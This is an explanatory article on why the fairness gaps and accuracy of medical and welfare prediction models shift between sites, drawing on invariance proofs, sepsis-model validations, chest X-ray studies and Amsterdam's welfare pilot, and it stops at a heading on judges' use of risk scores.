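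Only the first condition is easy to check in advance. It does not involve Y, so a hospital can compare unlabelled records from the two sites. To check the second, the hospital would have to know which patients at the new site are sick. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers must rely on background knowledge of which shifts are plausible.

A useful model cannot meet both conditions if prevalence changes within a group. A model is useful only if sick people's inputs differ from healthy people's. If sick and healthy people each look the same as before but more of the group is sick, more of the group's inputs look like those of sick people. The equalised odds condition then holds, but the demographic parity condition fails.

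A change in the definition of the disease has the reverse effect. Suppose developers built a sepsis model using the broader of the two official definitions, and a second hospital had identical patients and records but used the narrower one. Without retraining or adjustment, the model would flag the same visits there, so its demographic parity gap would be unchanged. But its true positive rate and the share of its flags that are correct could both change, perhaps more for one group than for the other.

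The table applies this reasoning to predictive parity as well.

| What differs at the new site | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of groups | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Prevalence within groups, while sick and healthy people look the same as before | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| Labels of people with the same features, while each group's features stay the same | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
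| Features of otherwise similar people | Can change | Can change | Can change |

When several shifts occur together, a gap is guaranteed to stay the same only if each of them would leave it unchanged.

### A disease that is rarer in one group

Suppose a model has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80 percent and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10 percent in both groups. At site 1, 20 percent of each group has the disease. At site 2, prevalence is still 20 percent in group A but 5 percent in group B. Within each group, the features of sick people have the same distribution at both sites, and so do the features of healthy people. The counts are for 1,000 people in each group.

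| | Site 1, either group | Site 2, group A | Site 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Sick and flagged | 160 | 160 | 40 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Flag rate | 24% | 24% | 13.5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 66.7% | 66.7% | 29.6% |

Equalised odds holds at both sites, because the model still catches 80 percent of the sick and wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy in each group. Demographic parity and predictive parity hold at site 1 and fail at site 2.

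Two formulas produce these figures. If π is the prevalence in a group, then within that group

P(D = 1) = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

P(Y = 1 | D = 1) = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The flag rate rises linearly with prevalence, with a slope of TPR − FPR, or 0.7 here, so a 15-point fall in prevalence lowers the flag rate by 10.5 points. The share of correct flags is easier to calculate using odds, because a flag multiplies the odds of disease by TPR / FPR, which is 8. At a prevalence of 20 percent, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 66.7 percent. At 5 percent, it raises them from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of 29.6 percent.

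The model's overall accuracy in group B rises from 88 to 89.5 percent, because the model is wrong less often about healthy people than about sick people, and a larger share of the group is now healthy. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would see a small improvement, even though 95 of the 135 flags in group B are false alarms.

Equalised odds carries over to a new population, but that is no reason to prefer it. If each flag leads to an invasive test, the hospital has good reason to care about predictive parity. The hospital may also want a lower flag rate in group B, since fewer people in that group are sick.

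### When the error rates change as well

The example assumes that prevalence can change while the error rates stay fixed. Medical students often learn this as a rule. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) as stable "for all intents and purposes", but notes that they can vary with prevalence.

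Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, think that doctors and policymakers often overlook how a test's sensitivity and specificity vary between populations. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. For instance, a person has diabetes if their fasting glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. Every measurement contains some error, so a test mostly misclassifies people whose true value is near the cut-off. Where average glucose is low, diabetes is rare, and a larger share of the people who have it are only just above the cut-off. The test misses a larger share of them, so sensitivity falls. Fewer healthy people are just below the cut-off, so specificity rises. In simulations that varied the average, sensitivity and specificity each varied by 30 percent.

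The effect also appears in some real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy. About a third of these meta-analyses showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

They also give a hypothetical example of a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent each. If a tenth of the doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, 78 percent of positive results would be correct. A second study, in the general population, reports a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent, which would make only 50 percent of positive results correct. A doctor who used the first study and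 adjusted only for prevalence would therefore trust positive results too much.

In the worked example, suppose the disease in group B at site 2 is milder as well as rarer, so that the group's true positive rate falls to 72 percent and its false positive rate to 8 percent. Equalised odds then fails too. It would still hold if the error rates had changed equally in both groups, but that is unlikely when prevalence has changed in only one.

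### Choosing inputs for an unseen site

Developers can also use the invariance conditions when they design a model. In Singh and colleagues' proposed method, a developer draws a causal graph, marks the expected shifts, and looks for a set of inputs that meets the fairness condition for the chosen measure. Y must also be independent of S given those inputs, so that people with the same inputs have the same risk at every site. The developer then trains a model on the inputs with a fairness constraint, using only data from the original site.

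A test of the method used simulated flu diagnosis. The model could use exposure to the virus, age group and body temperature. Sites differed in their mix of adults and children and in whether patients reported their own temperature or a clinician took it. A model with all three inputs lost accuracy as the sites grew less alike. Leaving out temperature kept accuracy steady but produced larger differences in error rates between age groups. Leaving it out and also requiring equalised odds during training kept accuracy high and those differences small. When sites differed only slightly, though, leaving out temperature lowered accuracy because it was still a useful input.

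A second experiment used about 24,000 intensive-care records to predict acute kidney injury. The researchers created the shifts themselves by reducing the share of women and deleting the results of one blood test for half of the patients in the test data. Adding the fairness constraint to a model that did not use that blood test cut the equalised odds violation by 47 percent and lowered a measure of predictive performance by 0.8 percent.

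The method cannot handle shifts in the direct causes of the outcome, since these can arbitrarily change the outcome within each group. For some causal graphs, the method has no usable inputs left. It is therefore important to know what kinds of shifts occur between real sites.

### Real shifts in a 2022 study

Schrouff and colleagues developed a statistical test for locating a shift and tried it on two medical tasks. The test checks whether the site directly affects each variable in the causal graph. Just comparing the sites' rates would not be enough, because one clinic may record more skin cancer only because its patients are older.

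The test therefore adjusts for the variable's causes. To examine diagnoses, the researchers first train a classifier to predict a patient's site from age and sex. They use its predictions to weight the records so that age and sex have the same distribution at both sites, then compare the weighted frequency of each diagnosis. They repeat the process on random resamples of the data. If the difference is significant, they add an arrow from S to Y. Images have too many dimensions to compare directly, so the researchers first reduce each case to the output of a model that predicts the diagnosis.

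In comparisons between random samples of the same data, where no shift existed, the test gave false alarms between 2 and 8.5 percent of the time, around the intended 5 percent. When some younger acne patients were removed to create a shift, the test detected it in age and diagnosis, and correctly detected no change in the images.

#### Skin conditions in the United States and Colombia

The first task was to classify skin conditions as one of 26 named conditions or "other", using photographs and the patient's age and sex. The developers trained an image-recognition network on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. They tested it on another 1,924 US cases and 1,843 cases from Colombia. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three.

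The model's fairness by sex carried over between the United States and Colombia, but its fairness by age did not. In the American data, accuracy ranged from 87.8 to 88.9 percent across four adult age groups, a gap of 1.05 points. In Colombia, it ranged from 81.9 percent for patients under 30 to 69.0 percent for those aged 65 and over, a gap of 12.86 points. The gap between men and women was about one point in both countries. The gap between skin types was also similar, at 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia, although few patients had the darkest skin.

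The test found a compound shift. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 for the US patients. After adjustment for age and sex, three conditions differed significantly in frequency. The images also differed. For example, among older women with one condition, the median number of photographs per case was three in the United States and five in Colombia. None of the invariance conditions held, so no fairness measure was guaranteed to carry over.

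The team also tested the model on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where the age gap was even larger, about 21 points. Adding Australasian cases to the American training data barely changed the age gap in Colombia, which went from 11.5 to 11.4 points on the stricter test of whether the model's first choice was right.

#### Intensive care in one hospital

The second task used data from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A model used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay would exceed three days. The team trained the model on patients from general medical, surgical and trauma units and tested it on 10,442 patients from two specialised cardiac units.

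Overall accuracy rose from 78.6 to 79.7 percent. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was close to average in the general units and well above average in the cardiac units. The gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7 points.

The test again found a compound shift, affecting age, sex, earlier illnesses, and treatments. It found no direct effect on laboratory results or length of stay, but it may have lacked the power to detect one. Schrouff and colleagues warn that their method can point to problems but cannot show that a variable is stable. They suspect the main cause was the reason for admission, which their data did not include.

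To make the model fair, they then adjusted its predictions until the general units met equalised odds across age groups almost exactly. The accuracy gap between age groups fell from about 7 points to 0.8 in those units, but in the cardiac units it rose to 11.4 points and the equalised odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The main text lists equalised odds among the properties that failed to transfer, but the supplement reports no significant difference in it between the two kinds of unit before the adjustment. The harm therefore seems to have come from fitting the correction to one kind of unit and using it in another.

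Selecting stable inputs would not have helped. Given the shifts the test found, no observed input met the conditions that Singh and colleagues set, so the method would have returned a model with no inputs.

### Proofs for group-specific prevalence shift

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives stronger results for a narrower problem. It studies the case in the worked example, where prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups while sick and healthy people in each group look the same as before. It proves that equalised odds always carries over here. The proof is short because the assumption is the equalised odds condition itself.

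They also prove that demographic parity can hold at both sites only in special cases. Either the model is no better than chance, or the changes in prevalence balance exactly:

(change in π for group A) × (TPR − FPR in group A) = (change in π for group B) × (TPR − FPR in group B)

In the worked example, TPR − FPR is 0.7 in both groups, so demographic parity can survive only if prevalence changes by the same number of percentage points in each. Predictive parity can survive only if the odds of disease change by the same factor in both. Neither is likely to happen by chance. In simulations, the equalised odds gap stayed near 0.03 however large the shift, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2.

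A common way to build a fair model is to try to remove all trace of group membership from its internal representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs and uses to make its prediction. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the representation has the same distribution in every group, the model satisfies demographic parity, which a group-specific change in prevalence can undo. If developers instead match its distribution across groups separately for people with the condition and people without it, the model satisfies equalised odds, which survives such a change.

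In their experiments, the first approach also lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 on Dutch, a standard tabular dataset, and raised the equalised odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. The second approach gave an AUROC of 0.89 and a gap of 0.03 on the same dataset, but on a dataset about crime in American communities it raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.28. Parikh and colleagues add that the second approach can hide real differences in severity. If sick patients in one group tend to be sicker than those in another, matching the groups gives the same representation to patients with different needs.

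### Correcting a model with unlabelled data

For organisations that need demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction that requires no labels from the new site. It has three steps.

The first is to estimate the new prevalence in each group. In its simplest form, this means solving the flag-rate formula for π. If the model flags 13.5 percent of group B at site 2, and its error rates are the same as before, then

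π = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05

The second step is to adjust each person's predicted risk. Prevalence in group B has fallen from 20 to 5 percent, so the odds of disease have fallen from 1:4 to 1:19. The correction multiplies the odds for each member of group B by the ratio of the new odds to the old, about 0.21. A member with a predicted risk of 60 percent at site 1 would have a risk of 24 percent at site 2. The third step is to choose a separate threshold for each group so that the flag rates match.

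The method needs labelled data from the original site and unlabelled records from the new one, with each person's group recorded. In the simulations, about 500 records per group were enough to bring the demographic parity gap below 0.05. In another simulated test, the correction reduced the gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and accuracy from 82.7 to about 81 percent. Most of the improvement came from the third step, since choosing new thresholds without adjusting the risks reduced the gap to 0.023.

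However, the equalised odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, and the predictive parity gap also grew. In the worked example, a hospital might reject this trade-off because matching group A's flag rate at site 2 would require flagging 240 of every 1,000 people in group B, when only 50 of the 1,000 are sick. At least 190 of those flags would be wrong, even with a perfect ranking. Demographic parity makes more sense where people distrust the labels, or where a law or policy requires equal selection rates.

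Unlabelled data also cannot show whether the method's main assumption holds. In the example of the milder disease, the true positive rate in group B is 72 percent and the false positive rate is 8 percent. The model would then flag 11.2 percent of the group, and the formula would put prevalence at 1.7 percent when it is 5 percent. A modest sample of confirmed diagnoses would reveal the error.

### Stability across mixes of groups

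*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a model as fair if its behaviour is stable when the mix of groups changes but the features and labels within each group stay the same. In one example, a model gives a positive prediction to 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. If q is the second group's share of the population, the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4q, which falls from 80 to 40 percent as q rises from 0 to 1. The size of the slope, 0.4, is the demographic parity gap.

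A model provably satisfies demographic parity if and only if its overall rate of positive predictions is the same for every mix of groups. Similarly, its true positive rates are equal across groups if and only if its overall true positive rate is the same for every mix of groups among people with the condition.

The method builds a stable model by training many simple models on data weighted to represent different mixes, then combining them so that the overall rate stays close to a chosen target. The guarantee covers a range of mixes and needs no data from the new site. But the gap between groups would not have changed under this type of shift even without the method, as the first row of the earlier table shows. The method adds control over the overall rate, which matters if, say, an agency has a fixed number of places to offer.

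Taturyan and colleagues tested the assumption on American survey data by training income-prediction models in California and using them in 11 other states with different racial compositions. The model trained with their method stayed closer to its target rate than the alternatives in all 11, but its rate still varied from state to state, which they attribute to differences between the states beyond the mix of groups. On one standard benchmark, the method also lost more accuracy than its competitors at low levels of unfairness.

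Retraining on recent local data does not reliably restore fairness. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models that predicted death, pneumonia and readmission after surgery in US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. The researchers trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, in a cohort of about 1.74 million surgical cases. Fairness gaps drifted both in the original models and in versions updated to maintain overall performance. During periods of drift, updating closed some gaps and widened others.

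### What the variables leave out

All these methods assume that G, X and Y mean the same thing at both sites. In the dermatology study, clinicians recorded most patients' sex in the American data, while the Colombian patients reported their own. Several clinicians supplied each American diagnosis, but biopsies confirmed some of the Australasian ones. The test compares how often each label occurs, so it cannot detect differences in how staff assigned it. Finding such differences takes someone who knows how each clinic keeps its records.

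Some variables also went unrecorded, such as the reason for admission in the intensive-care study. Schrouff and colleagues also mention the social conditions that affect health. If these differ between sites, a statistician may see their effects on the recorded variables but cannot adjust for them.

The mathematics also starts from a fairness measure that has already been chosen. Singh and colleagues explicitly assume that people at both sites want the same one, although Selbst and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on the setting. D records only the model's flag, not what a doctor or official does next.

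Finally, S treats a site's population as independent of the model, which leaves out the ripple effects that Selbst and colleagues describe. Singh and colleagues give the example of police who patrol where a model predicts crime, which affects the data the police later collect.

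## What tests at new sites have found

Some AI models keep almost all of their accuracy at a new site, while others lose most of it. Testers also differ in what they count as a correct prediction, so part of the gap between a developer's accuracy figure and an outside tester's may come from how each measured it. Tests of sepsis models, which several teams have run on large numbers of patients, show both effects.

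### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, based on three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same formula on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model flagged 18 percent of patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. The model also added little to what staff had already noticed. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

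The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic's developers used billing codes to decide which patients had it, although hospitals and departments bill differently. They also dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and did not credit the model for alerts after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects both the change of hospital and the different way of measuring success.

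A later study shows the hospital's effect more clearly because one team measured the same model at nine hospitals, across more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A higher sepsis rate does not by itself lower the AUROC, which measures only ranking. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

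*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures for each hospital. At the two hospitals where about 12 percent of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance. At the hospital with the lowest rate, 4 percent, it was 0.72. The link between sepsis rate and AUROC is much weaker among the hospitals in between, so a hospital could not have predicted its own result from its sepsis rate alone. One with a rate of 8.2 percent had an AUROC of 0.70, while one with 6.5 percent had 0.60.

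### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of five Epic models published between January 2018 and August 2025.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
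| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The deterioration model lost almost no performance on average, and the readmission model lost little. At a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, the readmission model had an AUROC of 0.69, close to the pooled figure, despite a different population and health system. Its AUROC fell further, to 0.51, in a narrower group of 467 patients in North Carolina who were taking intravenous antibiotics outside hospital.

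A model that performs well on average can also vary widely between sites. Across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, the deterioration model's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. For every model that Patel and colleagues pooled, at least 93 percent of the variation between results was beyond what chance would explain. The evidence behind the pooled sepsis figure is also narrower than it looks, because nine of the eleven results come from the nine-hospital study and the other two from Michigan.

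Epic responded that most of these studies tested its first-generation models. A spokesperson told TechTarget, in a statement published in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own data, and pointed to the 2026 validation in four health systems. Epic's point is fair for the current product, but many organisations were still using the first version in 2025.

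### Epic's second version

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues shares two authors with the 2021 one, Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh. It covered 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, and used the research definition of sepsis throughout. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests at three sites.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
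| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Correct alerts, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis patients excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The study also tested the first version, a fixed formula, at four sites under one definition, because hospitals had kept it running in the background. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7 and 14 percent of its alerts were correct, so differences between settings mattered a great deal even with the same definition. The second version did better at every site.

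This study cannshow how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed the problems with the original labels and inputs. All four health systems tuned the second version before using it, so the study has no result for an untuned copy.

Wong and colleagues think that the second version is better at spotting infections that patients bring with them than those that develop in hospital. That would explain its higher scores at Emory and MetroHealth, where more cases began in the emergency department. Despite its higher accuracy at Emory, the model gave less warning there. In the cases it caught, it flagged sepsis a median of 1.9 hours before onset at Emory, compared with 7.3 hours at Michigan.

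The exclusions in the last row of the table also differ between settings. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can run one. At Michigan, almost a third of sepsis patients met the definition before the model had a usable score. The 0.82 excludes these patients, but a hospital deciding how much to rely on the model would want to count them.

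To check whether the model was only flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, the researchers repeated the analysis using only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The results may still be biased because the hospitals were already acting on the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the model could help produce the label that makes its prediction correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the effect was small, but staff had already been getting alerts from the first version.

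False alarms remained common. A hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that differences between groups largely followed how common sepsis was in each group. They compared AUROCs rather than error rates at the alert threshold, so the result does not establish equalised odds.

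### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University developed on records from its main hospital between October 2014 and December 2015. Duke has used it in routine care since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

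This is a strong result for a model trained at an academic hospital in another state. The visits took place in 2020 and 2021, during the Covid pandemic and at least four years after the training data ended. Two of the four departments were not attached to a hospital. A preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also reports that the model performed similarly for Black and white patients at each site. About 30 percent of the patients in the training data were Black, while the share at the Ohio sites ranged from 3 to 30 percent.

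It is less clear how much accuracy the model lost in the move from Duke to Summa, because the preprint gives three different figures for its original AUROC: 0.882 for patients held back from training, 0.943 for later patients at Duke, and 0.83 in the discussion section. The overall AUROC at Summa was 0.92, so it may have fallen by about 0.02 or not at all.

The model's performance also varied more across the four sites than the AUROCs suggest. The free-standing department in Green had the highest AUROC, but if each department set its threshold so that 20 percent of alerts were correct, the model would catch 27 percent of sepsis cases there, compared with 76 percent at Akron City Hospital's department.

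### Why the two models' results differ

The studies of Epic's first version in Michigan and Sepsis Watch in Ohio differed in how they defined sepsis, which predictions they counted, which patients they included and who ran them. The gap between their AUROCs, 0.63 for Epic's model and 0.92 for Sepsis Watch, therefore may not mean that Sepsis Watch is more portable.

The definition of sepsis alone can change the AUROC by almost 0.1. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients at Mass General Brigham against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the research definition, and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. At Summa, a patient had sepsis if they had at least two general signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, signs of organ damage,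 and an order for a blood culture. Nobody has reported how Epic's model would do at Summa under that definition.

The cutoff time for counting predictions can matter even more. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Using the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic as the cutoff instead made no difference. The 2021 Michigan study excluded alerts that came after clinicians had acted. The Summa study counted predictions until a patient met all the criteria for sepsis, which may be some time after a doctor suspects it and orders tests.

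The patients differed too. The Michigan study covered people in hospital, and the Summa study covered everyone who came to an emergency department and stayed at least an hour. Most emergency patients go home the same day, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, including these patients raised the same model's AUROC. It was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department and 0.89 across all visits, two-thirds of which were emergency visits that ended without admission.

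MetroHealth, in Cleveland, is a closer comparison for Summa because it is also in northeast Ohio, its sepsis rate was low, and the 2026 study counted its emergency visits. Epic's second version had an AUROC of 0.92 there, the same as Sepsis Watch at Summa. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, 20 percent of Epic's alerts at MetroHealth were correct, compared with 16 to 24 percent of Sepsis Watch's alerts at the four Summa sites. The definitions still differed, and MetroHealth had tuned its model while Summa had not. Even so, most of the apparent difference between the two products disappears when the comparison uses similar patients and Epic's newer version.

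The easier population probably does not explain all of Sepsis Watch's success. Epic's first version never exceeded 0.84 in the 2026 study, even with emergency visits included. Sepsis Watch exceeded 0.84 at all four Ohio sites without local tuning. A favourable definition might explain some of that difference, but not obviously all of it.

However, Summa was a favourable site for Epic's model, which had done best at hospitals with low sepsis rates. About 3.4 percent of visits at Summa involved sepsis. The preprint cites the nine-hospital study as finding the opposite, that performance was worse where sepsis was rarer, and this makes the Summa result look more surprising than it is.

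The Summa study had fifteen authors, eleven of whom worked at Duke, which built the model, while university researchers tested Epic's model. Developers have an interest in a good result, and they make many decisions about exclusions and time windows that can affect it. But outside evaluators do not always report unfavorable results, as the two Epic studies with shared authors show. The Summa study was also retrospective, so staff there never acted on an alert from the model. A test by a group with no tie to Duke, using the research definition and stopping at the first sign of clinical suspicion, would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

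### A comparison of 171 studies

The sepsis results concern a few products. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) looked for a general pattern in 171 studies of medical AI that regulators had approved or clinics were already using. The studies covered 209,772 patients and compared models with human practitioners on the same cases.

When researchers tested models in the city or country where they were built, the models were right 82.9 percent of the time and practitioners 77.3 percent. In a different city or country, the models were right 74.1 percent of the time and practitioners 76.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

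The averages of 82.9 and 74.1 come from different models, which different researchers tested on different diseases, so the gap between them does not show how much accuracy any one model loses by moving. A blog post by Evans treats it as an 8.8-point drop in a model's own accuracy and calls it a home-field advantage. But if the studies across borders happened to involve harder tasks, their average would be lower even if no model had lost accuracy. The practitioners' scores are a partial check on this. They were only one point lower in the studies across borders, so the cases were probably not much harder for people. It is reasonable to conclude that models tend to lose some of their advantage across borders, but the size of the loss is unknown.

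Chen and colleagues argue from the same figures that models at new sites still perform about as well as practitioners, which could be valuable where specialists are scarce. Their evidence is weak for poorer countries, where it would matter most. In lower-middle-income countries, the models scored 76.7 percent and practitioners 82.2 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but these countries supplied only 4.9 percent of the patient groups, too few to rule out the models being substantially worse. No study came from a low-income country. Chen and colleagues also caution that matching local practitioners may not be good enough if those practitioners are overworked and poorly equipped.

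The review is also limited because it had to exclude 339 of the 510 otherwise eligible studies, which lacked data on patients or performance. Its search ended in January 2024, so the results provide little evidence about language models in medicine.

### Fairness in chest X-rays

Most tests at new sites report accuracy, and few report whether a model remained fair. One exception is the study by Schrouff and colleagues, in which the dermatology model's age gap widened in Colombia. The most systematic evidence comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether models can infer a patient's age, sex or race from an X-ray and use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis, and whether removing the shortcut makes a model fair at other sites.

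The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes how the researchers trained 3,456 models on one public collection of chest X-rays. The models had to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or to recognise an X-ray with nothing wrong. Some models had ordinary training, and others used one of five methods for making models fairer or more robust. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often a model missed disease. Closing that gap would meet one of the two requirements of equalised odds.

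The researchers measured how much a model had encoded about patients' demographics by freezing its internal representation and training a simple classifier to predict attributes such as age from it. Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger fairness gaps. For age, the correlation was 0.82 on the task of recognising a normal X-ray. Across all tasks, gaps between patients aged 80 and over and those aged 18 to 40 reached 30 percentage points.

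On data from the original collection, ordinary models missed an enlarged heart more often in one age group than in the other, with a gap of about 20 percentage points. Several correction methods closed the gap on the same data while keeping a similar AUROC.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections, from several countries. Models that had been more accurate on the original data were generally more accurate on the new data too, although each could still have lost accuracy. Fairness rankings carried over much less reliably. Across 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, the correlation between the models' fairness gaps on the original data and on the new data ranged from 0.98 to −0.50. It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three more. Where it is negative, a hospital that picks the fairest model on the developer's data will tend to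 get one of the less fair models on its own data.

The researchers traced the change to how the move affected each group:

new gap = old gap + (change in error rate for group 1) − (change in error rate for group 2)

In one example, a model was trained on a different collection and then moved to the one used in the main experiment. Before the move, it wrongly called sick women healthy about as often as sick men, with a gap of 0.1 points. After the move, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Removing the original gap could not have prevented this, because it was already close to zero.

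A developer usually has no data from future sites, so Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model using only the original data. They judged each rule by comparing the chosen model's gap at new sites with the smallest gap any model achieved there. On average over 42 settings, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in the original data. The best training method penalises a network whenever a second network can guess a patient's group from the first network's internal representation.

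That finding seems to conflict with the proofs of Parikh and colleagues, which show that equal error rates require matching the groups separately among the sick and the healthy. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that does this, but the simpler method had the smaller average gap at new sites. Their X-ray collections probably differed in more than how common each disease was, in which case the guarantee of equal error rates would not apply. The simpler method's advantage is also an average, so it does not guarantee a good result at a particular hospital.

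Removing demographic information also has drawbacks. Models with smaller fairness gaps on the task of recognising a normal X-ray had larger differences in calibration between groups, so the same stated risk corresponded to different actual risks in different groups. Yang and colleagues add that a model should use sex or age when it is a real cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer. They have less evidence on race than on age and sex, because only one of the five new collections recorded race.

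### Amsterdam's welfare model

Fairness corrections can also fail when a model moves from historical records to live use in the same city. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to identify welfare applications that might need investigation for fraud or error. Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, and that the developers reweighted the training data to correct this. In the live pilot, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned the project.

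## How decision-makers use a model's output

The framing trap that Selbst and colleagues describe is a danger wherever a judge, doctor or caseworker decides what to do with a model's output. Economists and statisticians have measured large differences between several American courts in how judges respond to risk scores.

### Reliance, automation bias and selective override

Reliance is how much seeing a model's output changes a person's decision. To measure it, researchers need to know what the same people decide when they don't see the output. Agreement with the output is a poor measure, because a judge who would have released a defendant anyway agrees with a recommendation to release without relying on it.

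Automation bias means relying too heavily on automated advice and failing to weigh other relevant information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, contrasts it with the opposite failure, in which judges systematically distrust a tool's advice.

Selective override means departing from a model's recommendations more often for some groups or kinds of case than for others. It isn't always a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges see things the tool does not, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But judges also react to things that reveal little about risk, such as a defendant's demeanour, and their own tiredness can affect them.

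### One tool in two courts

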